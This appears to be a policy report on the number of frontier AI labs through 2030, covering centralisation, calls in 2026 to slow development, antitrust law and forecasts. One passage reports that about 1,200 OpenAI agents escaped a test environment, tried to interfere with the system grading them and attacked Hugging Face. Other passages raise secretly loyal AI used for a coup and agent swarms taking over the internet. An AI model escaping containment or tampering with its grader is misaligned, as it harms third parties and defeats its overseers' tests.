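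China might respond by merging its own labs and trying harder to steal American models. It might even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A large government project could also be bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. And if Congress had paid for the project to beat China, politicians would find it hard to pause even with a large enough lead to do so. Davidson and Hadshar expect centralisation to intensify the race, but they say they could be wrong if China lacks the compute to respond. That possibility looks more important now than when they wrote, because chip controls have limited China's supply so much.

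They object to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Outsiders would have fewer independent experts to warn them of abuses. Without competition, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely, so the rest of the world would be weaker relative to it. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can supervise one project more easily than five. At worst, a small group could use the AI to carry out a coup, perhaps after secretly training it to be loyal to them.

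Supporters can reply that power may become concentrated anyway, if the leading company automates its research and leaves everyone else behind. A well-designed project could also have limits on its authority, outside inspectors and a duty to let private companies adapt and sell its models. Davidson and Hadshar accept that these measures would help, but point out that they would depend on policy, and an enormously powerful project could ignore them. Competing companies, by contrast, check one another because they need to survive.

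Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports both sides. Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance because it was a private company with other customers, and a government laboratory would have found refusing much harder. But the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, so having several labs is a check on the government only if more than one is willing to refuse.

Information security matters because anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the whole model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money for defending them and closer help from the intelligence agencies. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, its staff and buildings could give spies more ways in than several smaller labs would. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves, or require them to do so. Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation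 would do more to keep weights away from criminals and small states than from China, which would have the skill and an even stronger motive to steal them.

### One bad lab or one good one

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis objected that the number of projects matters even if they don't race. Each project is another chance to build an AI that escapes control, and a single failure could be catastrophic. If each project had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, five projects would have a 41% chance of causing at least one. But labs use similar methods and copy one another, so their failures would not be fully independent, and the number of projects matters less as their risks overlap more.

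*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* similarly argues that government control would mean fewer developers, and so fewer reckless releases and fewer people able to misuse the technology. It notes that governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, had some success with missiles and failed with cryptography. It also warns that a race between hostile governments could be more dangerous than one between companies. AI seems harder to contain than nuclear weapons because anyone can copy the weights, although the largest training runs still need data centres that are difficult to hide.

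Davidson replied that one good lab can also make the others safer. It might find a way to keep powerful AI under control, or show by experiment that the usual training methods are dangerous. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The reader doubted that companies would share such valuable discoveries with competitors. Davidson expects the benefit of one good lab to outweigh the harm from one bad lab for the next few years, but thinks this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending civilisation.

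Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation is probably harmful overall, though they are very unsure. Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of such a catastrophe below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% could reasonably accept a large concentration of power in exchange for even a modest reduction in that risk.

Others support planning for one project because they expect rising costs to leave only one anyway. Davidson and Hadshar answer that the market has room for a second project if revenue is more than double the cost of training, but that threshold is too low because competition lowers prices. Under the earlier formula, √(S/F), two labs can both break even only if customers spend at least four times one lab's fixed cost. Revenue in late 2026 was roughly five to nine times the fixed cost, enough to meet even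 this stricter condition. A single project would therefore require a government decision or a technical lead so large that nobody else could sell anything.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to interfere with the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Altman said AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

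On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The newsletter writer thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

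The letter said the labs faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab might prefer a general slowdown but none wants to go first. OpenAI's pause shows that a lab can slow down without an agreement, at least briefly and after a frightening incident.

Dario Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September. He argued that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he did not want them to stop training. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit*. His plan had three steps:

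- Labs would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. A model that reached a certain level of ability, such as breaking into computers unaided, would have to pass set tests before further development. The limits could also cover training compute and the use of AI to improve AI.
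- Democratic and non-democratic governments would agree on limits that inspectors could verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also responded favourably, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the five labs with frontier compute, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

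President Trump dismissed the idea that AI might take over the world as a "HOAX", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware). Later that month, he and six companies signed a White House accord that includes outside evaluators, as Amodei's first step does, but its main commitments do not include slowing down. Chinese state media were hostile too. Amodei had written that he wanted to preserve America's lead, and China Daily compared his plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

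### What antitrust law allows

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons, and they accept that the companies could ask Congress or the White House for safety rules.

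The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement existed. Companies can lawfully respond similarly to one another's public statements, and a few approving posts on social media are weak evidence of a binding deal. A written agreement to limit training compute would be much easier to challenge in court.

The main law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output. For most others, they apply the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output. It sees much less risk in an agreement to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable.

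Safety is a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court said Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A lab that argued that competition makes AI dangerous would face a similar objection.

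In 2021 the European Commission also fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. The AI labs' motives are very different, because they want to delay a potentially dangerous product, while the carmakers were restricting a safer one. But the case shows that an agreement about technical progress can be illegal even if it doesn't mention prices. American specialists had similar doubts about the AI companies' plans, according to *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* (Loupia, 2026).

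The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research from antitrust liability. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government no longer face triple damages. The law therefore helps labs that want to study safety together. It generally doesn't protect an agreement to limit research outside the joint venture, which a slowdown would require.

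Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start improving safety. Both can be right, because competitors would need a deal to set common limits but not to have evaluators inside each lab. Congress could protect such limits by law. The Justice Department could more quickly promise not to sue, but customers could still bring their own lawsuits.

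### Who would be part of an agreement

An agreement is easier to keep with fewer members, for the same reason that small cartels are more stable than large ones. Suppose that n labs share the market equally as long as they all keep to the agreed pace. A lab that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for a year, after which everyone races and nobody makes a profit. Let d be how much a lab values next year's profit compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/n this year, d/n next year and so on, which adds up to 1/(n(1 − d)). Breaking it is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds if

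d ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two labs would keep the agreement if each valued next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. With five labs the minimum rises to 80%, and with 15 it rises to 93%. Labs that expect the first very powerful AI to decide the race may care little about profits in later years, so even two of them might cheat. The calculation also assumes that the other labs notice a breach. Amodei's first step would make the second step more reliable, because outside evaluators could report a lab that trained a larger model than it had promised.

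The labs outside the agreement matter as much as the number inside it. In June 2026 Alibaba's best model was 8.1 ECI points behind the best American one. If American labs halved their pace to seven points a year and Alibaba kept improving at 14, it would catch up in about 14 months. It would probably take longer, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. But a long slowdown would still need either China's participation or much tighter chip controls.

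American newcomers would benefit from a slowdown in the same way. If the limits applied only to the leaders, companies such as SSI and Thinking Machines would have more time to catch up. A shared limit on training compute, though meant to reduce the dangers of competition, could also increase the number of competitors, because it would make staying competitive cheaper. If it halved each lab's yearly fixed cost, the market could support about 40% more labs under the earlier formula.

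The members wouldn't want newcomers to overtake them, and neither would people who supported the slowdown for safety reasons. Both would want the limits to apply to every lab, which would probably require a law and perhaps a licence. The law's effect on the number of labs would depend on its terms. If it let any lab train up to a certain level and required all labs to pass the same public tests to go further, new companies could still enter. A fixed list of approved companies, or a standard that only the current leaders' staff knew how to meet, would protect those leaders from competition.

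The Institute for Progress has tried to design a policy that avoids this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Most newcomers would be well below such a threshold. Fist and colleagues also want to avoid rules that concentrate power in a few companies or put more cautious labs at a disadvantage. Because they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, they recommend preparing for it now, with better reporting to the government and technology to verify agreements, and deciding later whether to use it.

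## Forecasts of the number of labs to 2030

A limit on the number of labs would matter most if the number would otherwise rise. Published forecasts don't show whether it will, because they count either new labs or new models, and neither count gives the total number of labs.

### New labs that catch up within two years

Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) is a forecasting question about how many labs will become leading labs within two years of their founding. "Leading" most likely refers to the relative test described earlier, a recent training run within a factor of 100 of the largest. The question closes on 1 January 2030.

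| Forecasters | Date | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | early 2025 | 43.8% | 37.9% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| 24 | by November 2025 | 48.9% | 36.4% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| 33 | November 2025 | 40.8% | 44.9% | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| 41 | June 2026 | 49.8% | 32.9% | 11.9% | 5.4% |

The June figures appear beside a related question, Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*. "0 or 1" gained less than one percentage point between the second row and the last, but "2 or 3" was briefly ahead in between. With so few forecasters, a few new answers can change the order. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, has hardly moved and is about two new leading labs in every row.

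One lab may already qualify. Thinking Machines released Inkling 17 months after the lab's launch, and the model probably used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than the required hundredth of the largest run with an estimate, which is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. Inkling would fall short only if another lab had already trained a model with more than 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is possible because the leading labs no longer disclose their compute. The June forecasts predate Inkling. If it counts, "0 or 1" will be correct only if no other new lab qualifies for more than three years.

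That looks unlikely under such a loose test. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $7 million, which many neolabs could afford, although the threshold rises as the largest run grows. Some forecasters may have read "leading" in its everyday sense of close to the best. The two-year deadline also excludes slower entrants. Reflection released Beam about two and a half years after its founding, so it doesn't count for this question even if it later catches up with OpenAI.

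### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning forecast how many large models developers will release. They start with all the computing power used for AI and divide it up in five steps:

1. Total compute grows by a median of 4.1 times a year. One forecast gave 3.4 and the historical growth of training compute was 6.3, and they gave the first figure three times as much weight.
2. Training released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Experiments, serving customers and other uses take the rest.
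3. The year's largest training run uses between about 5% and 50% of the training compute, with a midpoint of 16%.
4. Models in each size range share out the training compute. A range ten times larger gets between 8 and 12.6 times as much in total.
5. A computer draws random models in each range until it has used up that range's compute. It repeats the whole exercise 1,000 times with different assumptions.

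In 2023, for example, the released models in their data used a total of 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10²⁵. Models that used at least a tenth as much compute as Gemini Ultra accounted for about 90% of the total, which is enough for ten models averaging 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each.

Kumar and Manning expect that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval, median 165) and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶ (90% interval, median 81). But they expect the number of new models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute to stay at 14 to 16 a year.

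A simplified version of their calculation explains why one count soars and the other stays flat. Let L be the largest run's share of the year's training compute, and suppose that each tenfold step in size gets ten times as much compute. Then:

new models within a factor of ten of the largest ≈ ln 10 / L ≈ 2.3/L

With L at 16%, the formula gives a count between 14 and 15. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, because doubling it doubles the largest run along with all the others. The steady count near the frontier therefore follows mostly from the assumed value of L, and past values vary too much to be a good guide. GPT-3 used 46% of 2020's training compute, while the largest model of 2022 used 15% of that year's.

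Kumar and Manning gave more weight to low values of L for 2025 to 2028 because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. They named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. Inflection had already given up on frontier models by the time the paper came out in April 2025, and Mistral has stayed well behind the leaders.

They also tried their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. This is a weak test, since they had used data from the same years to build the method. Their forecast for the end of 2025 is a fairer test. It gave a median of seven models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range of three to 11. Epoch AI's estimates include at least three: Grok 3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4. If there were no others, the count was at the bottom of the range, but Google and other labs may have trained more without disclosing the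 compute.

### Epoch AI's three scenarios

A month later, Epoch AI published a projection that worked in the opposite direction. It estimated the size of the largest training run from chip spending, chip performance and training time. It then assumed a number of notable models per year and spread them across sizes much as in the past. "Notable" models are widely used, highly cited, expensive to train, historically important or the best of their time.

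| By 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run | $30bn | $200bn | $1,000bn |
| Notable models a year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| New models a year with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's median forecast rises faster than Kumar and Manning's, reaching about 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2028, when theirs is 47. The two forecasts are closer for models near the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run uses about 20% of the compute used by all training runs. With L at 20%, the simplified formula gives 11 or 12 models, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure.

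The conservative scenario assumes that disappointing progress stops spending from growing, and that only one or two developers stay at the top level. Its spending assumption already looks too low, because OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic have each secured about a gigawatt or more of data centre capacity, and a gigawatt typically costs $38 billion including buildings. The aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training alone, while Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centres to have around 100 by 2030. Epoch AI considers the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely.

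### Why more models need not mean more labs

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP rises from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, an average of 40 a year. Thirteen organisations had passed that threshold by the end of 2025. If each released three more such models a year, they would produce nearly all of the increase without any new labs.

A running total of models also never falls, so it still includes Inflection's largest model although most of the team left for Microsoft in 2024. The total depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one because R1 builds on V3, while a regulator might count them separately.

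The largest run's share of all training compute, L, limits how many labs can train at that scale in the same year. If the largest run takes half of the compute, there is room for two runs of that size. At 16% there is room for six, and at 5% for 20. But one lab can carry out several of those runs, so the actual number of labs can be far below the limit. Epoch AI left forecasting the number of developers to future work and did not model how regulation might affect its projections.

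### From 29 new labs to a number in 2030

The accounting at the start of the report can give a rough number of labs from the number of foundings. The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded in two years, but nobody knows what share of them will reach the frontier.

FutureSearch's median dates for the six start-ups it studied all fall after 2030, but its ranges give each some chance of getting there sooner. Linear interpolation between each start-up's 10th-percentile and median dates gives an expected total of about 1.2 labs by the start of 2030, or 4% of 29, before adding any chance for the other 23.

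Costs also suggest a low share. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports projections that each frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. The 29 neolabs had raised an average of $0.8 billion, and much of the money went to a few of them, so most could not pay for even one such model without raising more.

The table uses shares of 3% and 10% and starts with the four labs that were within seven ECI points of the best in June 2026. All the numbers are illustrative.

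| Scenario | Foundings | Share that reach the frontier | Entries | Exits | Labs at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few enter, two leaders drop out | 29 | 3% | 0.9 | 2 | about 3 |
| Few enter, one leader drops out | 29 | 3% | 0.9 | 1 | about 4 |
| More enter, three leaders drop out | 29 | 10% | 2.9 | 3 | about 4 |
| More enter, one leader drops out | 29 | 10% | 2.9 | 1 | about 6 |

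The second and third scenarios end with the same number of labs, but most of the leaders in the third are new. A customer or regulator would notice the difference, even though the total doesn't show it.

Exits are as uncertain as entries. Two labs left the ten-point group in the first half of 2026. Because a lab can fall out and return, as Meta did, the table counts a lab as an exit only if it is missing from the group at the start of 2030. The table leaves out labs founded after the 29, most of which would have little time to catch up. It also leaves out older companies that might enter, a more serious omission because older companies were the only entrants in the first half of 2026. In June 2026, Alibaba and Zhipu each needed to gain less than two points on the leader to join the four.

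Government action can change each part of the sum. The next table starts from the 3% scenarios, again with illustrative numbers.

| Action | What it changes | Assumed change | Effect on the number of labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier visas and fewer non-competes | foundings | from 29 to 35 | +0.2 |
| Public computing power for start-ups | share that reach the frontier | from 3% to 6% | +0.9 |
| Costly security rules without exemptions | share that reach the frontier | from 3% to 2% | −0.3 |
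| Looser chip exports to China | entries by existing labs | two Chinese labs catch up | +2 |
| Merger control that saves an independent lab | exits | one fewer | +1 |
| A single Western project | exits | three of the four leaders merge or stop | −3 |

If about 3% of new labs succeed, it takes about 33 extra foundings to make up for one exit, and at a 10% success rate it takes ten. A government that wants more frontier labs would do better to help promising ones survive than to encourage large numbers of new ones. This assumes that the extra labs are no more likely to succeed than other new labs. A visa that brings in a researcher as capable as Ilya Sutskever could add more to the number of labs than the table suggests.

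The size of the market could matter more than any of these policies. On Metaculus, nine forecasters gave a 70% chance in June 2026 that the top two labs' combined revenue would exceed an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2030, roughly nine times the late-2026 level. Under the earlier formula, the market could then support three times as many labs if the fixed cost of competing stayed the same. If the fixed cost also rose ninefold, the number of labs it could support would not change. At its recent growth rate, Anthropic's spending would rise ninefold in less than two years.

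### If AI does the research

All these scenarios assume that progress continues at roughly its recent pace. The largest uncertainty is AI systems that do AI research, because they could let one lab get far ahead of the others or let a small lab do the work of a large one.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for a runaway lead. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

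Whether recursive self-improvement speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues express the balance between research effort and this growing difficulty as a number, r. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1, but slows if r is below 1 because the extra effort can't keep up with the difficulty. Estimates from three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times as fast within about 18 months.

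At the recent pace, the seven-point ECI band equals about six months of progress. At ten times that pace, it would equal 18 days. A lab that was two months behind and did not also speed up would stop being a frontier lab almost immediately.

Other work gives reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) trace how strongly each step in the loop affects the next and multiply the effects together. If a 10% better AI produced 5% more research, and that research made the next AI only 3% better, the gains would shrink with each round. Their rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are too weak to keep accelerating by themselves, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. They also consider whether AI could improve at research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work.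 A lab with that sort of lead might not take many customers from its rivals.

In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters were also cautious, giving an 18% chance that six years of progress would fit into two, even if AI had already overtaken human researchers on month-long projects. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI automates projects of several months by mid-2028, so AI could meet that condition before 2030.

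A lab's supply of chips would become even more important if AI did the research. Today a small lab can partly make up for a lack of chips by hiring exceptional people, but automated researchers would need chips to run. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI can match them at today's running costs. A start-up with a hundredth of that compute could run tens of thousands, more than any lab employs now. It could then do far more research than it can today, but the larger developer would still have a hundred times as many researchers.

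Those researchers would also need chips for experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites evidence that some of the most important improvements in algorithms work differently at large and small scale. A small lab might then have a good idea but be unable to tell whether it works on a frontier model. Nobody outside the labs knows how much a lack of compute slows research. If better methods let researchers predict large-scale results from small experiments, having fewer chips would hold newcomers back much less.

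Models already available provide the best evidence that followers can catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that in rankings from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the gap between the first model and the tenth shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the first and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Developers tended to improve most at the skills where they trailed their competitors.

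Customers also spread their use more widely. In the same study, the effective number of developers on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, while AI was already writing more and more of the leaders' code. The effective number is one divided by the sum of the developers' squared shares of usage. Five developers with equal shares count as five, while one dominant developer and several tiny ones count as little more than one.

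Neither result proves that more labs have reached the frontier. The tenth-best model can come from the same company as the best, and users' votes may not distinguish between models on very hard tasks. People also choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy. On the ECI, Chinese labs were still several months behind in 2026.

Distillation may have helped the followers, but it could become less useful. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that imitation works badly on long tasks. A model can copy another's answers without learning to recover from its own mistakes, and an AI researcher that works for days will make many. Labs are also revealing less for others to copy. Even so, the paper leaves open how long the leaders' advantage will last.

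Newcomers' prospects therefore depend heavily on whether the leaders sell their best research systems. If they do, a start-up could rent thousands of automated researchers without first building a frontier model. If a fifth of the 29 neolabs then succeeded, there would be almost six entries. If one leader kept its best system private and pulled ahead, there might be no entries and three exits, leaving one lab. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the second possibility and finds that the gains stay inside individual labs when labs share little. But there isn't yet enough data to settle several of its key assumptions, so it can't establish how likely that possibility is. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), six participants raised the fear that nobody could catch up with the first organisation to automate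 research.

For now, the evidence that trailing labs are catching up is stronger than the case for a runaway lead, because it comes from measured results, while a runaway lead depends on a process that does not yet seem to sustain itself. But those measurements cover only released models, and labs use their best research systems internally first. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does inside each company and how fast that company's methods improve. Without such reports, public rankings could still show several labs close together after one had moved far ahead.
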